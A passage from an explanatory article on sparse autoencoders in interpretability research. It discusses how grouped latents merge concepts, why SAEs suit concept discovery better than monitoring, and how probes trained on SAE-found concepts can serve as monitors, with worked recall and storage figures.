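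Blocks can also merge unrelated concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram found three-dimensional blocks that each represented three separate features. The norm of such a block would show that at least one of the features was present, but not which. They tried to prevent this by mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but every selection rule they tested failed, including one based on JumpReLU. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses labelled image regions during training to try to make each group follow one concept. This again requires knowing the concepts in advance.

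Faint concepts may even become harder to detect, because a block's norm includes interference from all of its directions. If the interference has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, it exceeds 3.15 on 0.08% of tokens for a single latent but on 1.9% for a block of three directions. Most of the evidence comes from artificial data and image models, so the benefits for language models are uncertain.

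### Discovering with SAEs, monitoring with probes

Peng and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovery, when you don't know in advance which concept matters. For example, researchers have used SAEs to find which properties of news headlines predict how many people click on them. Simpler methods have usually done better at concept detection and steering, where the researcher starts with a concept.

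An unreliable latent does much less harm in discovery than in monitoring. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 headlines mention protests, and these have a click rate of 12%, compared with 10% for the rest. If a latent activates on a random 600 of the 1,000, the headlines it activates on still have a click rate of 12%, and the others have 10.1%. A monitor using this latent would miss 400 cases, but researchers looking for what predicts clicks would still see the link. They can then label every headline for protests directly and check the result without the latent.

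Discovery can reveal safety problems too. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used SAEs to find which properties of responses people preferred in data used to train language models. The study found that people often preferred toxic responses, and showing this did not require a latent that activated on every toxic response.

The two tools can therefore be used in sequence. People use an SAE to find a candidate concept, collect and label examples, and train a probe on the full activation vector. They set the probe's alarm level according to how serious a miss would be. The probe does the monitoring, so the SAE's cut-off has no direct effect on it. If a company has stored the activation vectors, it can also run the new probe on past conversations. Storing one layer's vectors for Gemma 2 2B at 16-bit precision takes about 4.6 kilobytes per token, or 4.6 terabytes for a billion tokens.

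Some researchers may object that the most important problems involve known concepts. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs could still become competitive on those problems, and Goodfire's detector of personal details is one case where they already are. The shortage of suitable labels, which Marks raised, is a more serious limitation, because discovering a concept does not give researchers reliable examples of it.

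The division of labour also fails for concepts that nobody has anticipated and that are too rare for the SAE to reveal. No probe exists for such a concept, so only the SAE could detect it, and the SAE's threshold is likely to be highest for these concepts. In the earlier model, a latent for a concept on 1 in 100,000 tokens had a recall of 18%. If the concept occurs ten times in the data under study, the latent has an 86% chance of activating at least once, assuming that the misses are independent. If it occurs three times, the chance is 45%. Even if the latent activates, someone has to notice that activation among millions of others.
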